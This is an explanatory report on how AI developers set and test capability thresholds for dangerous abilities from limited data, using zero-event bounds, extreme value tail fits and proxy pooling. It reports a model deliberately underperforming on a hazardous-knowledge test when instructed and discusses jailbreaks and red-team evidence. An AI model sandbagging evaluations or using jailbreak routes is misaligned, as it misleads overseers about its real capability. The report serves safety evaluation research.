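# Setting thresholds for extreme AI capabilities from limited data, and whether they hold when conditions change

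## What a threshold for an extreme capability is, and why the data run short

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The relevant abilities could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen technology companies promised to define the points at which the risks of their models would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

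Such a threshold is usually a description in words. To apply it to a particular model, the developer needs a cutoff on a particular test, expressed as a score, a success rate, or a task length. The threshold is about harm in the world, so even a sensible one can be given the wrong cutoff on a test.

### From a feared harm to a number

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how an evaluator can set a threshold. The evaluator first settles which decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. The next steps are to choose a threat model, meaning a broad category of danger such as novices gaining the skills of experts, and then a risk scenario, which specifies who attacks what. The evaluator uses the scenario to identify a critical capability, often a bottleneck that attackers struggle to get past, and then asks how much of that capability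 is dangerous. In the paper's worked example, which concerns employees who attack critical infrastructure from inside, a model reaches the threshold if its code can spread through a network and do damage 10% of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same last step at Google DeepMind, which maps each threshold to a "concrete, measurable score" on its tests.

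A laboratory troubleshooting test from OpenAI shows how a developer gets from a capability threshold to a cutoff on a test. In OpenAI's scheme, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, explains OpenAI's hypothesis that one main bottleneck for novices is bench work, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a procedure and seldom write down. OpenAI therefore built TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used, with three questions for each that introduce an error and describe the failed result. The model has to find and correct the error. Twelve independent PhD experts supplied human scores, and OpenAI took the 80th percentile, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold". GPT-6 Astra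 scored 48.44%. The 36.4% figure is a cutoff for this test, while the capability threshold is still defined by the help a model can give novices.

Gekker and colleagues say that a threshold should be easy to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts should agree on whether a result exceeds it. TroubleshootingBench does well on measurement and agreement, but its correspondence to the threat is weaker. It compares a model with experts, while the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, and the novice still has to carry out the advice by hand. Raman and colleagues call model capability in general an imperfect proxy for risk. OpenAI accordingly treats Astra as High as a precaution, based on the model exceeding the cutoff on three of four tests, and allows that laboratory studies with people may change the classification.

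Since both the cutoff and the score contain error, a developer may want a warning before a model reaches the cutoff. An alert threshold is a lower cutoff that gives this warning. On TroubleshootingBench, it might be 30% (an invented figure). The gap between the two cutoffs has to cover measurement error and whatever the model could gain before the next test. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing within a margin of the critical level as well as at it, and Raman and colleagues want safety margins wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the risk estimate.

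### What a model can do, and how often it does it

Capability is the best a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to draw the ability out. Propensity is how often the model does something under given conditions. A test score reflects both. Astra refused some TroubleshootingBench questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose from 48.44% to 63.46%. Both figures are above the cutoff, but if the cutoff had been 55%, the way refusals were counted would have determined whether Astra exceeded it. Deliberate underperformance can also make a score understate capability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, although its knowledge had not changed.

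Capability and propensity also call for different evidence. One reproducible success establishes a capability, but even many failures may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. A propensity is a rate, so both successes and failures count in estimating it. Much of the direct evidence on the statistics of extremes measures propensity, as rates of unwanted outputs, and applying it to capability requires a further argument.

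### Three shortages

The first shortage is of human reference scores. Twelve people are too few to estimate an 80th percentile precisely, since only two or three of them score above it. If the twelve were a random draw from all relevant experts, the binomial distribution implies that the range from the sixth-best score to the best would contain the true 80th percentile only about 91% of the time. A cutoff at the level of the top 1% of experts would be even harder to set. The chance that none of the twelve reaches that level is 0.99 to the power 12, or about 89%, so a developer could not determine the cutoff from these scores alone.

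Hard tasks are also scarce. OpenAI reported that in an outside test by the security firm Pattern Labs, the earlier model GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded from the failures on hard challenges that the model would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. But a model able to solve half of all such challenges would fail a random four of them about 6% of the time. Repeated attempts at a single task can also be too few. In a simulated network attack, the system ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its first tries, then succeeded once in 30 tries in a later round. A system with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so the first result was not good evidence of inability.

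Dangerous outputs are the third thing in short supply. Developers hope to see none and often see none, so it is unclear how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

### What zero events can show

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and none is dangerous. The natural estimate of the rate is zero, but as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes in a review of older work, a clean sample does not justify the conclusion that the risk is zero. A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be without making the clean record surprising. If each answer is dangerous with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* answers are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

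(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule for complications they had not yet seen, when the sample is larger than 30.

After 1,000 clean trials, meaning trials with no dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 uses would produce about 300 dangerous answers. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the test has not ruled out rates up to the bound. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 for the general finding that very small failure rates need very many trials to demonstrate. Even a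 rate of 1 in 100,000 is not necessarily reassuring, because *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn improbable events into eventual certainties.

The rule also assumes independent trials, but trials in real test sets are seldom independent. Writers often produce families of prompts from one template, and a model that handles one prompt safely will probably handle the rest of its family safely too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the usual correction from survey statistics. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1.9. A thousand prompts then give about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles, to roughly 6 in 1,000. Kaur warns that this correction is a first approximation, though assuming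 independence certainly makes the bound too low.

Kaur argues that clean tests, meaning those that find no harm, still provide evidence, and the arithmetic supports this. If the harm rate is either 1% or half that, a clean run of 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, and existing public tests can easily be that large. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000 and the lower is still half of it, the same shift takes 46,049 prompts. At 1 in 100,000 it takes 460,514, more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the feasible maximum. Better attacks could reduce the number of prompts needed. If a red-team campaign would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and once in ten against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts when the higher harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Those success rates are illustrative. To learn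 the real ones, an evaluator needs a reference model that is known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a measurement.

### Making few data go further

When more testing is not feasible, the remaining options are statistical. The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme end, and a tail quantile is the value that only a stated small fraction of cases exceeds, for example one in 100,000. For unwanted outputs, each case may be a query, and its value may be the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows the target behaviour. A developer may have 1,000 queries for evaluation and want a forecast for 100,000 queries in deployment. The highest elicitation probability in the larger set will probably exceed any in the smaller one, so the developer has to extrapolate beyond the data.

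Extreme value methods do this by fitting a curve to only the highest observations and extending it. The analyst chooses the level above which observations are included, called the fit threshold. If the analyst uses the top 50 of 1,000 queries, the fit threshold lies just below the fiftieth-highest value. The only reason to move it is to improve the curve's fit. The fit threshold is separate from the cutoff, which is the largest forecast risk the developer will accept before adding safeguards. Lowering the fit threshold to include more observations does not change how much risk is acceptable.

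Another option is to use a proxy dataset, a larger body of related data that stands in when direct data on the target are scarce. Scores of several hundred biologists on a related exam, if they existed, might show how far above the average the best experts usually score, and that pattern could make an estimate based on twelve scores more stable. The gain in precision depends on assuming that the two sets of scores have similarly shaped distributions, and twelve scores are hardly enough to test that.

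### When conditions change

Every estimate so far concerns cases like the ones in the sample. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to estimate a cutoff and the cases where it is applied. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts places no bound on the harm rate in use without a further assumption linking the two kinds of prompt, because the harm might lie entirely in queries that the test almost never includes. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

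Four kinds of shift matter most. The inputs may change, as when a user rephrases a question or writes in another language. The tasks may also change. The scale may grow through more queries, more attempts at each query, or bigger models. Over time, test material leaks into training data and new threats appear.

A cutoff can hold under one of these shifts and fail under another because each shift affects a different assumption. For example, a limit on a model's success rate in a single attempt may still hold when the task is reworded. But a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts has a 33% chance of at least one success in twelve, so the limit is misleading if an attacker can try again. An average score on TroubleshootingBench does not depend on how many people use the model, but it may depend heavily on which protocols the test contains. Astra's results suggest that the choice of protocols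 matters. The model beat the TroubleshootingBench cutoff by 12 points but fell about 13 points short on a sister test about well-known published protocols, although OpenAI set both cutoffs at the 80th percentile of experts.

As time passes, a threshold can err in either direction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge ended, and Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor. An inflated score raises a false alarm. The unsafe error is to miss a real danger, which can happen when novices gain better tools and need less help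 from the model than they did when the developer chose the cutoff.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can establish the assumptions under which an extended tail or a borrowed dataset gives the right answer, but not whether a real model meets them. Controlled experiments can test the extrapolation itself by varying only the sample size. Experimenters can then change the inputs to learn how much of the accuracy depended on them staying the same. Studies with people test the link between a score and what someone can do with a model's help. Records across many models show whether a cutoff means the same thing on other tasks and in later generations, but they don't control for what else changed. Checking a predicted rate against real use requires data from deployed systems. Developers' reports are the best source on how companies choose cutoffs and what they do when a model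 crosses one, but they are weak evidence on whether the cutoffs were right.

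## Statistical theory: extrapolating a tail from few observations

Any forecast for 100,000 queries from a sample of 1,000 depends on an assumption about how the tail continues past the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, narrows down that assumption. Its main result is that, under fairly mild conditions, the far end of almost any smooth distribution follows one of a small family of curves. The same mathematics applies to the elicitation probabilities of queries, which measure propensity, and to the exam scores of experts, which bear on capability.

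### Two limit theorems

Suppose an analyst takes *n* independent draws from one distribution and keeps only the largest. As *n* grows, the largest draw usually creeps upwards, so the analyst subtracts one constant and divides by another to hold it in place. Under the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if this rescaled maximum settles into any limiting distribution other than a single fixed value, the limit is a generalized extreme value distribution. Up to a shift and a change of scale, the probability that the maximum is at most *z* is then

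H(*z*) = exp[−(1 + ξ*z*)^(−1/ξ)], or exp(−e^(−*z*)) when ξ = 0.

The parameter ξ determines the shape of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the chance of exceeding a level falls only as a power of that level, as in the Pareto distribution that economists use for large incomes. When ξ is negative, the tail stops at a finite upper limit. When ξ is zero, the distribution is called the Gumbel distribution, which is the limiting case for exponential, normal and lognormal data.

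The exponential distribution shows how such a limit arises. A single draw exceeds log *n* + *z* with probability e^(−*z*)/*n* (logarithms are natural throughout). All *n* draws therefore stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−*z*)/*n*)^*n*, which tends to exp(−e^(−*z*)) as *n* grows. The maximum grows as log *n*, while its spread around log *n* stays the same.

Working with maxima wastes most of the sample. To fit the distribution above to 1,000 queries, an analyst would have to split them into, say, 20 blocks of 50 and keep only the 20 block maxima. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem lets the analyst use every exceedance instead. Let X be the value for a random case and *u* the fit threshold. As *u* rises towards the top of the distribution, the excess over *u* comes to follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

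P(X − *u* > *y* | X > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−*y*/σ) when ξ = 0.

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the same tail shape as before. To see why, suppose that all *n* draws stay below some level with probability exp[−(1 + ξ*z*)^(−1/ξ)]. Taking the logarithm and dividing by *n* shows that one draw exceeds the level with probability about (1 + ξ*z*)^(−1/ξ)/*n*, which is the generalized Pareto curve again.

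Both theorems require independent draws from one distribution, and families of prompts written from a single template break that condition. They also require that a limit exists, which rules out some coarse scores. For example, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of laboratory troubleshooting, has 156 questions. If any expert has some chance of full marks, then the best score among enough experts is 100%, and no rescaling gives it a non-degenerate limiting distribution. The theory can only approximate such scores, and only well below the ceiling. Both theorems describe a limit and don't specify how many draws, or how high a fit threshold, an analyst needs for a good approximation.

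### Choosing the fit threshold

Extrapolation is possible because of a property called threshold stability, which *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) describes for very long human lives. If exceedances of *u* follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, then exceedances of any higher level *v* do too, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). A curve that is right just above the fit threshold is then right at every higher level, including beyond the largest observation.

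In real data the property holds only approximately, and only above a high enough threshold. A low fit threshold includes ordinary observations from outside the tail, which bias the curve, while a high one leaves few exceedances and makes the estimates of ξ and σ noisy. With 1,000 queries, a fit threshold at the median leaves 500 exceedances and one at the 99th percentile leaves ten.

The normal distribution illustrates how large the bias can be. Its tail shape parameter, ξ, converges to 0, but slowly. Around the top 5%, the normal tail bends like a generalized Pareto tail with ξ of about −0.2, and at the one-in-1,000 level the matching ξ is still about −0.08. Even with no sampling error, a generalized Pareto curve that matches the height, slope and bend of the normal tail at the top 5% under-predicts the extremes. It puts the one-in-100,000 level at 3.6 standard deviations above the mean,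 when the true figure is 4.3. Values above 3.6 standard deviations occur about fifteen times as often as the forecast implies.

*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) calls it inappropriate to set the fit threshold at a fixed percentage of the data, because the share used in the tail model should shrink as the sample grows. In an invented example, an analyst might use the top 50 of 1,000 queries (5%) but the top 1,000 of 100,000 (1%). The larger sample allows a more precise estimate from data further into the tail. Analysts often refit the model over a range of fit thresholds, plot the estimates of ξ, and choose the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly level. With few exceedances, the plot fluctuates throughout, so the choice becomes a matter of judgement.

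That judgement adds uncertainty that the usual error bars leave out. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) reports that existing methods typically treat the fit threshold as known once the analyst has selected it, and that relying on a single threshold leads to badly calibrated uncertainty. The paper proposes a double bootstrap, a resampling procedure that carries threshold uncertainty through to the final estimate.

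### From a fitted tail to a quantile

Let ζ be the share of the data above *u*. A case exceeds some higher level *x* if it first exceeds *u* and then lies more than *x* − *u* above it, so

P(X > *x*) = ζ[1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this probability equal to a small target *p* and solving for *x* gives the tail quantile:

*x* = *u* + (σ/ξ)[(ζ/*p*)^ξ − 1], or *u* + σ log(ζ/*p*) when ξ = 0.

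This example sets *u* = 0 and σ = 1, so *x* counts scale units above the fit threshold. The top 50 of 1,000 queries are the exceedances, so ζ = 0.05. The table gives the levels exceeded by one case in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

| Tail shape | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| ξ = 0 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 22.5 |

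The heaviest of these tails is a little over twice as high as the lightest at one in 1,000, about where the data end, and more than five times as high at one in 100,000. With ξ = −0.2, the tail cannot exceed 5, and the forecast is already close to that limit.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from *k* exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√*k*, provided that ξ is above −1/2. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses this standard result to plan sample sizes. For *k* = 50 and ξ near 0, the standard error is about 0.14. Tail shapes of −0.2 and 0.2 both lie within one and a half standard errors of zero, so a sample of 50 exceedances could easily have come from any row of the table.

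The analyst must also estimate σ from the same 50 exceedances. Samples that give a high estimate of ξ tend to give a low estimate of σ, which offsets part of the error. When both are estimated, the standard error of the middle figure, 8.5, is still about 4.1. If the analyst knew that ξ was 0, the standard error would be about 1.2. Much of the apparent precision of simpler methods comes from fixing ξ in advance.

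Adding data reduces the standard error on ξ slowly. Reaching 0.05 takes 400 exceedances, or 8,000 queries at the same 5% share. Comparing two models takes even more data. Zhou calculates that to detect a difference of 0.1 in ξ with 80% power, a standard test needs about 1,570 exceedances, or some 31,400 prompts, from each model. The formula for the standard error is also less trustworthy in small samples, where developers would most want it, because the normal approximation behind it may be poor, as *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* notes.

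Other estimators are more precise but require further assumptions. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the *k* largest observations to the (*k* + 1)th largest. For a heavy tail, its standard error is about ξ/√*k*, or 0.03 for ξ = 0.2 and *k* = 50, against 0.17 by maximum likelihood. However, it can return only positive values, so using it rules out bounded and exponential tails in advance. Its bias also grows as *k* increases to include observations from the body of the data. Its quantile formula, *x* = *u*(ζ/*p*)^ξ, is simpler than the general one and follows from it by setting σ = ξ*u*.

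### The Gumbel-tail line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method for language models on the case ξ = 0. They start from each query's elicitation probability *p* and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The conversion keeps the queries in the same order and stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a forecast made on this scale can never convert back to a probability above 1. A probability of 1.1% becomes −1.5, 37% becomes 0, and 99% becomes 4.6.

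Now suppose that the largest scores behave like draws from a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β. The share of queries scoring above ψ is then

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)).

High in the tail, e^(−(ψ−μ)/β) is tiny. Because 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, the share is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β), and so

log S(ψ) ≈ (μ − ψ)/β.

The logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. The score that one query in *n* exceeds has S = 1/*n*, and substituting this gives

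ψ(*n*) ≈ μ + β log *n*.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the top score. The tail-quantile formula gives the same relationship when ξ = 0, with β in place of σ.

Suppose that in an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the score is −1.5 at the one-in-100 level and −1.0 at the one-in-1,000 level. The formula *p* = exp(−e^(−ψ)) converts these scores to elicitation probabilities of 1.1% and 6.6%. The line rises by 0.5 for each factor of ten, so it reaches −0.5 at one in 10,000 and 0 at one in 100,000, or probabilities of 19% and 37%. The forecast is that the worst query among 100,000 will work more than one time in three, even if no query in the evaluation set worked as often as one time in ten.

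Jones and colleagues offer an analogy for why the tail should be Gumbel on this scale. When developers train language models with more computation, the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Picking the best of *n* queries is also a kind of optimization, and −log *p* is the model's loss on the target answer, so a similar relationship might hold. They present this as intuition and rely on experiments for support.

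Assuming a straight line in ψ is equivalent to assuming that the chance of drawing a query with a loss below some small value is proportional to a power of that value. This is plausible if some queries bring the elicitation probability arbitrarily close to 1. It fails if the probability has a lower ceiling, for example if no query in the distribution can push it above 40%. The scores then have a finite maximum, and extending the line far enough gives scores above it.

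### Where to plot the top scores

Jones and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores and the logarithms of their estimated shares. The true shares are unknown, so the analyst estimates each one from the score's rank. The usual estimate, called a plotting position, is *i*/(*m* + 1) for the *i*-th highest of *m* scores. With 1,000 queries, the top score's estimated share is 1/1,001.

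This position is correct on average for the share but not for its logarithm, which the line uses. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (2026) shows that the average gap on the log scale for the top observation approaches Euler's constant, about 0.58, as the sample grows, and warns against mistaking this plotting bias for a fault in the model. For 1,000 queries, the average logarithm corresponds to a rarity of about one in 1,780. The gap shrinks quickly for lower scores and is only about 0.05 at the tenth-highest. Gringorten's 1963 positions, (*i* − 0.44)/(*m* + 0.12), put the top score at one in 1,786, which almost removes the gap.

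The forecast also depends on the direction of the regression. Jones and colleagues regress the log shares on the scores and then solve for the score. Regressing the scores on the log shares instead gives a flatter forecast, unless the points lie exactly on a line. The two slopes differ by a factor of the squared correlation, so with a correlation of 0.95, the scores forecast by Jones and colleagues' method rise about 11% faster.

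### Three terms in the forecast error

These details add up to a measurable bias, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate from the other ways the forecast can fail. They define the error as the forecast minus the highest score in the deployment set, so a positive error is over-prediction and a negative one is under-prediction. For *m* evaluation inputs and *n* deployment inputs from the same distribution,

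error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder.

They measure these terms in units of the tail's local slope, which is how much the score rises when inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer. In the worked example, this slope is 0.5/log 10, or about 0.22.

The rank term is the error that would remain if the tail were perfectly straight. It arises because the top evaluation scores are plotted at fixed positions, although their true rarities are random. For a given number of top scores and a given ratio *n*/*m*, the distribution of this term in slope units is the same for every model. Its mean is usually positive, and is negative only when the line uses many scores and extrapolates a short way. With ten scores, the mean is about 0.8 slope units when the deployment set is ten times as large as the evaluation set, 1.5 at 100 times and 2.3 at 1,000 times.

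Schwarzer and Niekum trace the bias to four effects, which they calculate for a line through the top ten of 44 evaluation inputs and a deployment set of 891. Placing every score too low on the rarity scale raises the line by 0.15 slope units. Placing the top scores too close together makes the line too steep, which adds 0.93, and the direction of the regression adds 0.50. The fourth effect subtracts 0.58, because the forecast is for the score that one input in *n* exceeds, and the highest of *n* scores is on average somewhat rarer than that. The total bias is +1.00 slope units.

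In the worked example, the true one-in-100,000 score is 0, but a line through the top ten of 1,000 scores would on average forecast about 0.46, which corresponds to a probability of 53% instead of 37%. This error is in the safe direction because it overstates the probability. If the tail is straight, an analyst can remove the bias entirely by regressing the scores on their average log rarities and reading the line at the average log rarity of the deployment maximum. No correction removes the scatter. In the case with 44 evaluation inputs, the rank term has a standard deviation of about 3 slope units, equivalent to misjudging the rarity of an input by a factor of about 20. Better use of the same ten scores could cut the mean squared error by at most about half.

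The curvature term depends on the model. If the tail is heavier than exponential, scores rise increasingly fast as inputs become rarer, so the line falls below them and the term is negative. With a lighter tail, the rise slows and the term is positive. For an exact generalized Pareto tail, the ratio of curvature to slope is ξ. Suppose again that the scores at one in 100 and one in 1,000 are −1.5 and −1.0. The line forecasts 37% at one in 100,000, but a tail through the same two points reaches 70% if ξ = 0.2 and 20% if ξ = −0.2.

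For many tails with ξ = 0 in the limit, including normal and lognormal ones, the curvature term slowly shrinks relative to the rank term as the evaluation set grows. For a lognormal tail, the relative curvature falls roughly as 1/√(log *m*), so it is about 70% as large for a set of a million inputs as for a set of a thousand. For Pareto and bounded tails, the curvature term stays comparable in size to the rank term as the set grows.

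The occupancy term arises when a rare kind of high-risk input is missing from the evaluation set and present in the deployment set. It equals the amount by which the highest score of the rare kind exceeds the highest score of the common kind, or zero if it does not. Since it enters with a minus sign, it can only push towards under-prediction. If a fraction ε of inputs belongs to the rare kind, the probability of missing it in evaluation and meeting it in deployment is

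(1 − ε)^*m* × [1 − (1 − ε)^*n*].

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that works 80% of the time. With 1,000 evaluation queries and 100,000 deployment queries, there is about a 90% chance that the jailbreak appears in deployment but not in the evaluation. The evaluation scores could then lie on a perfect line and the forecast could be 37%, even though the deployment set would contain about ten queries that each work 80% of the time.

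Fitting a better curve cannot fix this, because all the evaluation scores come from the common kind of query. The case is consistent with the limit theorems, since in a large enough sample the rare kind would supply all the top scores and the theory would describe its tail. For the top ten scores to come mostly from the rare kind, the evaluation set would need about 60,000 queries, which would include six rare ones on average. At intermediate sizes, a few rare queries enter the top ten by chance, and the forecast varies widely from sample to sample. Schwarzer and Niekum found under-prediction on real user prompts and responded by retraining the model to make its tail easier to forecast.

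The decomposition assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. If they do not, the error also includes the difference between the two distributions' tail quantiles at the deployment level, which can be positive or negative.

### Fitting a whole family

All these methods discard most of the sample. An analyst who knows which family the entire distribution belongs to can use every observation to estimate its parameters, then calculate the tail from them. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, worked out how much data this saves. They require an estimate within 10% of the true tail probability *p*, with 95% confidence. Simple counting needs roughly 480/*p* observations to achieve this, or 48 million when *p* is one in 100,000.

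For exponential data, the number of observations needed grows only with the square of log(1/*p*). The estimated tail probability is e^(−λ*x*), where λ is the estimated rate, so a 1% error in λ becomes about 11.5% at the one-in-100,000 level, because log(100,000) is about 11.5. The analyst must therefore know λ to within a little under 1%. About 107,000 observations are enough according to Ahn and colleagues' formula, which their simulations suggest is conservative. Pareto data with a known starting point need the same number despite their heavy tail, because their logarithms are exponential. Gaussian data with a known variance need only about 15,000.

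The saving in observations depends on choosing the right family of distributions. Ahn and colleagues describe a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A Gaussian fit puts the chance of exceeding 16.3 at about 4 in a million, while a generalized Pareto fit to the same data puts it about 1,000 times higher. A large sample does not prevent this error, since the mean and variance can be accurate to several digits even when the family is wrong. The wrong family can also fit the middle of the data well. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introductory essay on the theory, gives the example of human height, which is close to normal only within two or three standard deviations of the average. A normal curve for the whole population underestimates how tall the tallest people are.

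As a baseline for their own method, Jones and colleagues assumed that the scores of all the evaluation queries were normally distributed and calculated the expected maximum from their mean and standard deviation. Hundreds of unremarkable queries therefore determine the forecast for the worst one, even though the worst one may come from a different process.

Generalized Pareto fits avoid that assumption, but they can be inefficient. Ahn and colleagues found that, even when the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution, fitting one by a common method took more observations than simple counting for probabilities of one in a million or higher. When they drew from a different heavy-tailed distribution, more than a billion observations did not bring the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability within 10% of the truth at any fit threshold they tried. Counting needs 480 million observations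 in the same case. They conclude that counting may be the better choice in this range. But a developer with 1,000 queries cannot estimate such a small probability by counting, and an answer to within a factor of ten may be enough to decide on a safeguard. The analysis covers only heavy tails, but it shows that a tail fit is a way to get a rough answer from too few data, and that anyone who can sample at deployment scale should do so.

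For capability thresholds, the only way to get a number is often to assume that all the scores follow one family of distributions, such as the normal. Suppose twelve experts average 30% on a test, with a standard deviation of 8 points (invented figures). A generalized Pareto fit to the top two or three scores would be useless. If expert scores are normal, the level of the top 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or 48.6%, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. That standard error covers only the sampling of the experts, not the possibility that the best specialists are further ahead of their colleagues than a normal distribution implies.

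## Statistical theory: borrowing from a proxy dataset and carrying a cutoff to new data

Neither twelve expert scores nor 50 exceedances are enough to determine the shape of a tail. A proxy dataset, such as the results of earlier models on the same queries, may help. Statistical theory gives a rule for how much weight to give the proxy data and identifies cases where using them makes the estimate worse. The same theory applies when a developer sets a cutoff on one collection of cases and wants to use it on another.

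### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines the target's own estimate with the average of a group of related datasets. Suppose the true tail shapes in the group vary around a mean with variance τ², and the target's own estimate has sampling variance *s*². If the analyst puts weight *w* on the target's estimate and 1 − *w* on the group mean, and knows the group mean well, the expected squared error is

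*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²τ².

The first part comes from the noise in the target's data and the rest from the target's distance from the group mean. The sum is smallest when

*w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

With 50 exceedances, the standard error of the tail shape ξ is about 0.14. If the true shapes in the group have a standard deviation of 0.05, the weight on the target's own data is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0196), or about 11%. If the target's data give ξ = 0.2 and the group mean is 0, the pooled estimate is 0.02, and its standard error falls to about 0.05. Under the tail-quantile formula with ζ = 0.05 and σ = 1, pooling lowers the one-in-100,000 level from 22.5 to 9.4 scale units above the fit threshold.

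That drop is reasonable if the target belongs to the group. A true shape of 0.2 would lie four standard deviations from the group mean, so noise is a much more likely explanation for the high estimate. But a new kind of model might have a heavier tail than any earlier one. The pooled forecast would then be less than half the true level, which is an error in the unsafe direction. The weight depends on τ, which describes the group, and the target's own estimate doesn't change it.

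The analyst has to estimate τ too, usually by taking the variance of the estimated shapes across the group and subtracting the part due to sampling error. If each proxy dataset also has only 50 exceedances, the estimated shapes have a variance of about 0.022, nearly all of it from sampling error. The analyst would need more than 150 such datasets to bring the standard error of that variance down to 0.0025, the size of τ² itself. With 2,000 exceedances in each, four or five datasets would be enough. A few large proxy datasets are much more useful than many small ones for deciding how far to trust the group.

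### The hydrologists' version

Hydrologists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because engineers need to know the size of very rare floods at places with short records. In regional frequency analysis, as *Fast and direct nonparametric procedures in the L-moment homogeneity test* (2016) describes it, analysts group sites with similar hydrology and transfer information to the site of interest. The classic form is the index flood method. *A regional Bayesian POT model for flood frequency analysis* (2008) writes its assumption as

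flood quantile at the site = site's scale factor × regional quantile.

The scale factor, often the average annual flood, comes from the site's own record. The regional curve, which has no units, supplies the tail shape.

A developer could treat expert scores in the same way. In the earlier example, twelve experts averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the top 1% of experts on a larger proxy exam score 1.8 times the average (also an invented figure), the estimated level of the top 1% on the developer's test is 54%, compared with 48.6% under the normal assumption. Multiplying by the ratio also raises the standard error from 2.3 points to 4.2, not counting any error in the ratio itself. Unlike floods, test scores have a ceiling. If the twelve experts had averaged 60%, the method would have put the top 1% at 108%, so an analyst would need to rescale the scores before borrowing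 a ratio.

The method works only if the sites are homogeneous, meaning that their distributions are identical once the analyst divides by the scale factor. *A regional Bayesian POT model* states that similarity between river basins is necessary for homogeneity but does not guarantee it. Likewise, scores on two exams in the same branch of biology could have very different upper tails if one exam rewards a skill that only a few specialists have.

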